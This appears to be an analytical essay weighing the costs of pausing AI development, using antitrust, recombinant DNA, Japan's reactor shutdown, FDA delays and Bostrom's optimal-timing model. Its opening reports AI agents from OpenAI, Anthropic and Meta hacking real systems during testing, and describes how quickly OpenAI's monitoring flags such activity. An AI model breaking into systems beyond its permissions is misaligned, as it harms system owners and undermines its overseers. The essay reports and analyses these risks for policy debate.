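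OpenAI also had weeks to act between the first warning signs and the breach. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. That is fast enough for an attack that takes days, but a system that could do the same damage in half an hour might finish before anyone had to decide whether to stop it.

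Axios reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing.

### How likely must the uncorrectable errors be?

Premise 3 holds for loss of control to a system that can resist or outpace correction. It probably also holds for a seizure of power in which AI replaces the people who might have refused to cooperate. The premise doesn't hold for most errors of haste, including the release of most published models, economic dependence and the spread of weapons knowledge. The asymmetry argument therefore works only if the uncorrectable errors are likely enough to justify what people give up by waiting.

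The earlier two-period example can show roughly how likely that is. The technology had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose that most of the dangerous outcomes are correctable and cause a loss of 50, while a share *s* of them are uncorrectable and cause a loss of 500. Going ahead now is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × [500*s* + 50(1 − *s*)] = 85 − 45*s*.

A wait that reveals whether the technology is dangerous is still worth 81, so waiting is better if *s* is above about 9 percent, or equivalently, if the overall chance of uncorrectable error is above about 0.9 percent. This threshold is higher if people learn less from waiting, and lower if the uncorrectable loss is greater.

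| What waiting reveals | Required chance if the uncorrectable loss is 500 | Required chance if it is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, for certain | About 0.9% | About 0.08% |
| The truth, half the time | About 2.9% | About 0.26% |

As before, the government goes ahead if the truth does not emerge, so if people learn nothing by waiting, waiting is no better than going ahead now, whatever share of errors of haste is uncorrectable. But if people do learn, waiting can be the right choice even when only a small minority of those errors are uncorrectable.

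Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, because there are no similar past events and no precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for the asymmetry argument, since the right choice in the example may depend on whether the chance is 0.3 percent or 3 percent.

Their own description of the risk still gives some support to waiting. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Waiting is most valuable when people can expect to learn something this decisive. But the astronomers gave up nothing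 by taking measurements, whereas a pause in AI development would postpone benefits while researchers looked for the answer.

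## Has excessive caution been put right in the past?

A pause in AI development does less harm if people can later recover what they gave up, and premise 2 of the asymmetry argument assumes that they can. Specialists in American antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and cartels, have argued about a similar assumption for forty years. Many believe that a mistaken ban does longer-lasting harm than a mistaken permission.

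### The opposite asymmetry in antitrust law

They take this view from Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge. Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, considers what judges should do about business practices they don't fully understand. For example, a manufacturer might give each dealer the exclusive right to sell its products in a territory. This reduces competition between the dealers but may encourage them to provide better service, and a judge often can't tell which effect matters more.

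If the judge wrongly allows a harmful practice, the firm can overcharge its customers. But high prices attract rivals, so the harm shrinks over time. If the judge wrongly forbids a useful practice, the decision becomes a precedent, and any other firm that does the same risks a penalty. Easterbrook writes that the benefits "may be lost for good". Wrongly allowing a practice corresponds to haste and wrongly forbidding one to excessive caution, so this asymmetry is the reverse of the one defenders of delay rely on.

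Easterbrook gives several reasons why people seldom correct a mistaken ban. Some firms profit from the ban because it protects them from competition, and other people get used to it. Judges also rarely hear evidence against it, because a firm accused of the banned practice will usually deny it. Admitting the practice and explaining its benefits could lose the case. A ban on training large AI models might last for similar reasons. Businesses that compete with AI would want to keep it, and nobody could demonstrate the benefits of models that nobody had trained.

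He also argues that most cooperation between firms is beneficial and that a wrongly permitted monopoly often does little damage. These claims are about how likely and how large the harm is, and they would favour permission even if both mistakes were equally easy to correct. According to *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021), his view that mistaken bans do more harm is now deeply embedded in antitrust law.

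Jonathan Baker, another law professor, finds it "hard to credit" the claim that bad precedents outlast market power. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and 28 percent lasted at least ten, although antitrust enforcement had cut most of them short. General Motors, IBM and Kodak dominated their markets for decades. By contrast, the Supreme Court abandoned one mistaken precedent after seven years and another after ten. Lower courts can also interpret a bad precedent narrowly, and Congress can change the law.

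His two precedents are weaker evidence than they look. *Appalachian Coals*, which lasted seven years, was a mistaken permission that let coal producers sell through a joint agency. *Schwinn*, which lasted ten, was a ban, but other bans have lasted much longer. Easterbrook mentions a doctrine that the Court overruled in 1984 after 37 years. In 2007 the Court overruled a 1911 ban on agreements that fix retail prices, though experts still disagree about whether that ban was a mistake, and the Court had begun to narrow it within a decade. Mistaken bans and mistaken permissions can both last for decades, and neither kind clearly lasts longer.

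Baker also makes a point that resembles premise 3. Easterbrook relies on rivals to correct a mistaken permission, but a dominant firm may be able to keep rivals out. Microsoft protected its Windows monopoly by excluding new internet browsers and the programming language Java, both of which would have made it easier for other operating systems to compete. A mistaken permission is then hard to correct because it has weakened the rivals who would correct it.

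When a court does overrule a bad precedent, customers who went without a cheaper product in the meantime get nothing back. The same can happen when a restriction on technology is lifted.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the danger, and their open letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July. It asked scientists to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria.

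Nobody could enforce the request, and many scientists protested. Even so, everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to continue it. They proposed resuming research with safeguards suited to the risks of each experiment, according to a timeline from the National Academies. The full moratorium had lasted about seven months.

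Stricter rules followed in June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines specifying how securely laboratories had to contain each kind of experiment. The NIH also told scientists not to release any altered organism into the environment for the time being. That summer the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop some of the work at Harvard. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend their higher-containment experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the issue. The following February the council let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the national ones.

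Relaxing the guidelines took a lot of effort. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, estimated that the controversy took up between a third and a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978. The revised guidelines were ready in December 1978.

After that, changes came more easily, because the guidelines now had a revision procedure. An advisory committee discussed each proposed change in public, and the NIH director then decided. The Congressional Research Service (1982) lists many modifications. In January 1980, for example, the NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80 percent of all studies. The rule against releasing altered organisms lasted longer.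 The first authorised release, of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, took place in 1987.

People could correct the rules partly because research had continued under them. In the late 1970s, government scientists in a high-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the result. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone this kind of experiment, so a lasting moratorium would have kept them from learning that the danger was smaller than they feared.

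Many people also wanted the restrictions to end. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an experiment that alarmed many scientists also attracted entrepreneurs. An overcautious rule is easier to correct when the people it restricts know what they are missing and can argue for change.

The harm done by the delay is harder to establish. American regulators approved one early product, human insulin made by bacteria, in 1982. If the restrictions delayed it by a year, diabetics mostly lost a year's access to a better product, since they already had insulin from pigs and cattle. A slow start may also have postponed later products, including some vaccines, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if those had arrived sooner. The evidence is consistent with a small and mostly recoverable loss, but it doesn't prove that the loss was small or recoverable.

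### Japan's reactor shutdown

The losses are easier to estimate in Japan, because the restriction affected electricity, which almost every household already used. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. By May 2012 Japan had taken all its reactors off the grid, which had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity before the accident. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which cost more.

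In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied whether higher electricity prices killed people by making them heat their homes less. Each region had a single electricity company, and prices rose most where the company had depended heavily on nuclear power and replaced it with expensive fuel. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but only 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Neidell and colleagues could therefore compare similar months in places with different price increases, using data from 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014.

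They first estimated that a 10 percent price rise reduced households' electricity use by about 3 percent, mostly after two months, when people had seen their bills. They then estimated that each hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028 percent, compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C. Finally, they found that cold was more deadly when electricity cost more. Each 10 percent rise in price increased the effect of a freezing hour by about 0.01 percentage points.

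On these figures, higher electricity prices caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities contained 28 percent of Japan's population, so Neidell and colleagues estimate that over 4,500 people died nationwide. They compare this with a projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation, and conclude that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did.

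That conclusion depends on the national figure. The 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 attributed to the accident. Reaching 4,500 requires assuming that people elsewhere had similar weather and responded to prices in the same way. The price effect was also statistically significant only below freezing, so the estimate depends on a small part of the year. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution that fossil fuels cause.

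The number of people the accident killed also doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown could only prevent future accidents at other plants. If the estimate of 4,500 deaths is right, running those plants would have been as deadly only if Japan could have expected more than three further accidents like Fukushima within four years, or had some chance of a far worse one. A complete shutdown lasting several years therefore looks excessive, but some reactors may still have been unsafe to run.

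Besides raising prices, Japan ran campaigns that asked people to save electricity, for example by setting air conditioners no lower than 28°C. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and estimated that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, about seven times the yearly rate that Neidell and colleagues found.

He and Tanaka found that most of these deaths occurred on very hot days, while Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of heat. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. According to He and Tanaka, higher prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and public appeals and social pressure explain most of the rest. If so, many people died because of how the government handled the shortage. It could have shut down the reactors and still urged elderly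 people to keep their air conditioning on.

Japan has only partly reversed the shutdown. Lasting restarts began in August 2015, and the restart of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2026 brought the number of restarted reactors to 15, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) reports that nuclear plants generated 101 terawatt-hours in 2025 and forecasts about 123 for 2035, still less than half of their 2010 output.

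Restarting a reactor also revives older problems. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is one of three plants whose spent-fuel pools will be full within five years, and that Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal. The country restarted the plant to meet high electricity demand during a global oil crisis, so the drawbacks of doing without nuclear power had become unusually obvious.

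Even a full restart of Japan's nuclear plants would not undo the losses. Replacing nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014. Cheaper electricity later would not refund the households that paid for it, and nobody can compensate the people who died of cold or heat.

### Slow drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide whether the evidence for each medicine is good enough to approve it. It can harm patients by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one.

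In a 1985 *Cato Journal* article, Dale Gieringer tried to compare the harm from delaying new drugs with the harm from unsafe ones. He estimated that delays at the FDA caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, and that the agency prevented about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, by being stricter than foreign regulators. His lowest figure for delay is more than twice his highest figure for unsafe drugs.

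These numbers should be read with care because the estimate for delay covers a nearly sixfold range and the journal belongs to a think tank that favours less regulation. Gieringer also compared the FDA with other regulators rather than with an unregulated market, so his figures are weak evidence about the value of drug regulation as a whole. A count of this kind can easily miss dangerous drugs that companies never submitted because they expected the FDA to reject them.

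A single total also hides differences between diseases. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculate how strict a trial should be to minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. They use American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from each error, then calculate the best threshold for that disease.

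The usual threshold of 2.5 percent was far too cautious for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments. The best threshold was 27.9 percent, which would let through about 279 of every 1,000 ineffective drugs instead of 25. Those extra failures are worth accepting because a looser threshold also lets more effective drugs through, and patients who are likely to die soon have less to lose from a drug that does not work. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual threshold was slightly too lenient.

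AI policy could go wrong in the same way. A single limit on computing power might be too strict for a system that only designs drugs and too loose for one that can act on its own.

The FDA has corrected some of its excess caution. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, explains that the agency eases its standards for seriously ill patients who have few other options. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. That year the FDA also introduced accelerated approval, which lets some drugs for serious diseases reach patients based on early evidence.

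People with AIDS had campaigned for changes like these. They could do so because they knew which drugs they were waiting for and could see their friends dying in the meantime. Victims of delay usually don't know they are victims. FEE's article *A Deadly Caution* (2015), which argues that the FDA is far too conservative, describes them as lying in an "invisible graveyard". When the FDA approves a bad drug, by contrast, newspapers can name the people it harmed. Officials therefore have more reason to avoid approving a bad drug than to avoid delaying a good one, and an overcautious rule can last until its victims organise.

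Faster approval came too late for patients who had already died, though survivors may recover some of what the delay cost them.

### Policies recover more often than people do

| Case | Have people lifted the restriction? | Has anyone made good the losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes; the moratorium after about 7 months, many of the strictest rules within 6 years | Probably most of them, though the records are poor |
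| Japan's reactors | Partly; 15 of 54 reactors in 15 years | No |
| Drug approval | Partly, with faster routes for serious diseases | Partly for patients who survived, not for those who died |

In all three cases people were still able to correct the policy, and did so at least in part, which suggests that mistaken restrictions are not generally permanent. But each correction required somebody to notice the harm and spend years pressing for a change. Correction was slowest in Japan, where many local residents feared the reactors and an idle reactor gave them no new evidence of its safety.

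However, two of the three restrictions probably caused thousands of deaths, which cannot be undone, so premise 2 is false for much of the harm in these cases. History better supports the weaker claim that a society that has been too cautious can usually still change its policy. Defenders of delay can accept this and rely on premise 3, but they then have to count the deaths from a pause as real and permanent losses.

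The DNA case supports the asymmetry argument best, but it resembles only some proposals for AI. The scientists stopped a narrow set of experiments for a few months, then soon replaced the moratorium with rules they could revise. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter proposed in 2023 was fairly similar. A treaty that halts large training runs for decades would be more like Japan's shutdown. It would affect many more people, and by the time governments wanted to end it, the skilled teams and the equipment might be gone.

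### Technologies that left no record

These cases may also make excessive caution look easier to correct than it is. Biologists had already joined DNA from different organisms before the moratorium, and Japan had already built its reactors, so people knew what they were giving up. If a restriction stops a technology before anyone has shown that it works, people may not miss it or campaign to lift the restriction. A company that abandons an idea because approval would cost too much may never write it down.

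Suppose governments impose ten excessive restrictions. They later lift six, but the other four each end a technology for good. If historians know about all six lifted restrictions but only one of the others, they will conclude that governments corrected six out of seven, or 86 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent. Nobody knows how large this bias is, so a few well-documented corrections can't show that excessive caution is normally corrected or rule out a permanent abandonment of AI.

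The successes of caution are also missing from the historical record. A restriction that prevented a disaster may look like a pointless delay, because the disaster never happened. The record of haste is incomplete too, since a mistake that killed everyone would have left no one to describe it.

Comparing countries can fill part of the gap. When one country approves a drug years before another, researchers can see what happened to patients in the first and estimate what patients in the second lost by waiting. Gieringer's comparison with foreign regulators depended on this. If every country paused AI development, researchers would have no such comparison, so a pause that lasted too long would be harder to recognize as a mistake than if only one country had paused.

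## Which losses from delay can never be made good?

If AI would have cured fatal diseases, a pause in its development could cause permanent losses like the deaths that followed Japan's reactor shutdown, but on a much larger scale. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could have saved most of them, each year of needless delay would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths.

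Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* centers on these deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI sometimes do. The patient may die on the operating table. Without the operation, the risk on any one day is small, but the disease will probably kill the patient within months. The disease is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the condition lasts, while the operation is a step risk, which the patient runs once. It makes sense to wait for a better surgeon, but not for long. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades.

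This answer depends on whose interests count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. On the impersonal view, human extinction in 2030 would be far worse than everyone now alive dying of old age, because only extinction would leave no descendants. On the person-affecting view, the only loss from extinction is the years that people now alive would otherwise have had.

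### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence, which is close to the difference between world life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing, giving everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average and die mostly of accidents and other external causes.

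Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching it gives 40. Launching is better if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, launching now raises life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

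By the same numbers, the average person would lose 1,400 years from immediate extinction and 1,360 years if excessive caution meant never launching, both compared with a successful launch. The loss from excessive caution is still bounded, as premise 1 of the asymmetry argument requires, but the bound is 97 percent of the loss from extinction.

### How long should people wait?

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculates the best date. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research continues, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The average person's expected remaining years are then

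E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400.

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. These two effects balance when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The date when it reaches that level is

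*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the risk is already below that level, launching at once is the best choice in the model. If safety research achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the level is 97 percent, as in the simpler calculation.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and halves every year, so that *r* = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. People should then wait until the risk is about 3.4 percent, which takes 3.9 years.

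| Launch after | People alive today who have died | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | 50% | 700 |
| 1 year | 2% | 25% | 1,025 |
| 3.9 years | 9% | 3.4% | 1,231 |
| 10 years | 22% | 0.05% | 1,099 |
| 20 years | 39% | Almost zero | 865 |
| 28.9 years | 51% | Almost zero | 700 |

The first year of waiting adds 325 expected years per person, so some delay is better than launching immediately under the model. But waiting 20 years instead of 3.9 loses 366 expected years per person, and waiting about 29 years is as bad as launching today with an even chance of extinction. On this view, someone who dies in year 15 of a 20-year pause loses more than a thousand expected years, and nothing the survivors do later can restore those years.

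If people ran the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* again each year, its advice would change because the risk falls in the meantime. After one year in this example, the risk is 25 percent and the remaining wait is 2.9 years. The launch would therefore not be postponed forever, as a commenter on the paper had worried it would be.

The best wait varies a lot with the starting risk and the speed of safety research.

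| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for the 31-year entry, but its own formula gives 31, as another commenter noticed.)

Very fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, but if research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. Under the model, the best choice is therefore to launch immediately at a 50 percent risk of extinction if researchers can reduce that risk by only 1 percent a year.

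These waits are probably too short, because everyone in the model has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. With about eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people who die are old, so a short wait does less harm to the population than it does in the model. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, close to the real one, the best wait in the worked example rises from 3.9 years to about 5.6.

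Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. By the same formula, a patient with five years to live should want the launch after about 14 months. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so that person would lose almost nothing by waiting many years. Bostrom accepts that old, ill or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people do. He adds that a government giving extra weight to the worst off should wait less.

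### Discounting and risk aversion

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years to them today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. For them, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent.

Discounting affects the best launch date mainly when safety research is slow. It leaves the wait in the worked example at 3.9 years, but if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, it changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

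Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this by making each additional year worth less than the one before. In his main version, doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as good, so a person would accept that gamble only with at least a 60 percent chance of surviving. This usually makes the best wait somewhat longer. With a 3 percent discount rate and life after the launch twice as good as now, the best wait in the worked example rises from 3.2 years to 3.6. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 4.4 years.

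These changes leave most waits under ten years unless safety research is slow. But they show that the 97 percent figure depends heavily on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the next one.

### A short pause at the end

So far the risk has been assumed to fall at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to make the fastest progress once the dangerous system exists, since they can then test it directly and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

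The first 1.3 years of a pause at that point remove almost half the remaining risk, while the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and about nine months if it starts at 20 percent.

Bostrom also considers what people should do if they can shorten the time it takes to build the system. Suppose it would normally take ten years to build and the risk starts at 20 percent. In his model, the best plan is to build it immediately, if that were possible, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by cautious deployment.

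This advice assumes that the system cannot cause a catastrophe until somebody launches it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. If a superintelligence could escape from a laboratory, building it sooner would leave researchers less time to prepare for the most dangerous moment. The advice also requires developers to stop for a year or more just when they have the most to gain by continuing.

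In another version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time they cut its risk by another 20 percent. The best plan is then a rule rather than a fixed date, similar to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. Developers launch earlier if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results make it reasonable to stop waiting.

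Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### Five months or ten million years

Bostrom gave almost the opposite advice in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He supposed that humanity might eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, which contain about ten trillion stars, and that each star could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settlement, which looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

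However, galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 percent of that time. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would also reduce the expected total by 1 percent. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed.

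In the 2026 model, a year's delay deprives people now alive of about 2.4 percent of the years they could gain, because 2.5 percent of them die during that year. When the risk is low, reducing it by a percentage point therefore justifies only about five months of delay. The future population of the galaxies would lose about a billionth of its time from a year's delay. The essay and the later paper differ so much because they consider different beneficiaries. People who die before the technology arrives lose its benefits permanently, while people who don't exist yet can still benefit if it arrives late.

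Bostrom's 2003 essay and his 2026 analysis are consistent, because the essay already said that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. Bostrom says he might never do an impersonal version of the 2026 analysis.

Many people care about future generations without counting each possible person equally. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considered a modest version of this concern, in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who care only about themselves should wait 8 months before launch, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, which lowers their life expectancy to about 1,008 years and the risk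 at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

In the worked example, the same sacrifice would extend the wait from 3.9 to almost ten years and reduce the risk from 3.4 percent to less than 0.1 percent. So the case for launching quickly weakens considerably if people care even a little about their descendants.

The impersonal view also has a problem. Bostrom's galaxies could hold more than ten trillion possible people for each person now alive. Another commenter, who supports faster development, objects that present people then count for almost nothing, and calls this a "ghastly moral stance". A government that took the view literally could justify almost any sacrifice by its citizens for a slightly lower risk.

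### Objections to the life-years model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations. He calls the passage that limits Bostrom's paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". Policymakers may take the paper's conclusions as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one ethical view implies.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but he thinks its implications are worth working out separately because a more complicated ethical view might include it. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if every possible future person counted equally. A critic replied that governments plan nuclear waste storage over centuries, and that caring less about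 future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. This distinction matters because even a little concern for later generations adds years to the wait.

The same critic argues that earlier generations, using the paper's reasoning, would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. This is only partly right. With a prize of 1,400 years, the gamble is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds about 3 percent, and no medieval ruler could have offered such odds. But if the prize were a billion years, one chance in ten million would be enough. The method therefore needs some limit on how much extra years can count, because without one it would justify staking humanity on such a chance.

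#### Whose consent?

Häggström also objects that the paper considers how well people's lives go but mostly leaves out what they want. He suspects that the average person would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but it points to a problem with the surgery comparison. A heart patient accepts the risk of an operation for herself, while a company that launches a superintelligence accepts the risk for everybody, including people who would have refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before any such launch.

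Bostrom answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that a patient makes the final decision but still needs an analysis of the risks and benefits. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on the result when the patient is all of humanity and people would choose different dates.

Another objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would then be about as good for life expectancy as never launching. Most people would find it monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about humanity's survival should prefer it to a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, because it leaves survivors. Bostrom replies that his simplest model shows only what raises life expectancy,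 not what is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing a risky technology to develop, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Life expectancy therefore can't settle the question by itself.

#### Would people really live for 1,400 years?

The model also assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend everyone's life enormously and that nothing else would. Commenters questioned both assumptions, because rich people might keep the treatments for themselves and ordinary medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Some also pointed out that an AI catastrophe could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to enslave everybody else. The table shows how much such possibilities change the result of the simplest calculation.

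| Assumption | Launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's original figures | 97% |
| One person in ten receives the longer life | 77% |
| One person in a hundred receives it | 25% |
| Ordinary medicine has an even chance of achieving the same in time | 49% |
| A catastrophe is as bad as 1,400 years of life are good | 49% |

After most of these changes, launching at risks most people would consider appalling would still be better than never launching. But the changes also make waiting more attractive, because people lose less by it.

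Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait. He says that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because those 50 years would carry the same risk of death as less than ten years do now. He is less hopeful about preserving people's bodies until doctors can revive them. He thinks the technology may already work, but hardly anyone uses it. Bostrom models the speed of safety research in detail but, as one commenter complains, never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. More specialized AI systems might produce such a breakthrough, so a pause that allowed them would lead to fewer deaths than one that stopped all AI research.

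Some people also think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so further centuries would add little. This view would favour a longer wait, because an early launch would mainly endanger the young. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable today partly because old people are so often ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

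### Do these deaths leave society able to correct its mistakes?

Deaths during a delay refute premise 2 for the people who die, but they don't refute premise 3. Defenders of delay can still reply that society keeps its ability to correct its mistakes.

The reply is much weaker on a person-affecting view, which counts only existing people. People who die before a change of course cannot benefit from it. In Bostrom's model, 61 percent of the people alive today would still be alive after 20 years, and 29 percent after 50. If a society ended its pause after 150 years, the correction would benefit only people born after the pause began, so someone who holds a person-affecting view would have no reason to value it. The reply therefore works only for those who also care about later generations, or about humanity's survival for its own sake.

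Even so, Bostrom's model gives people who count only those now alive a reason to lean towards caution. In the worked example, the average person loses 531 expected years if the launch comes 3.9 years before the best date, but only about 74 if it comes 3.9 years after. A launch would have to be 25 years late to do as much damage as the early one. The difference is smaller when research is slower. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best date is 9.4 years away, and the average person loses about 210 expected years if the launch is 9.4 years early and about 80 if it is 9.4 years late. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves every year, a launch seven months early or late loses three or four years either way.

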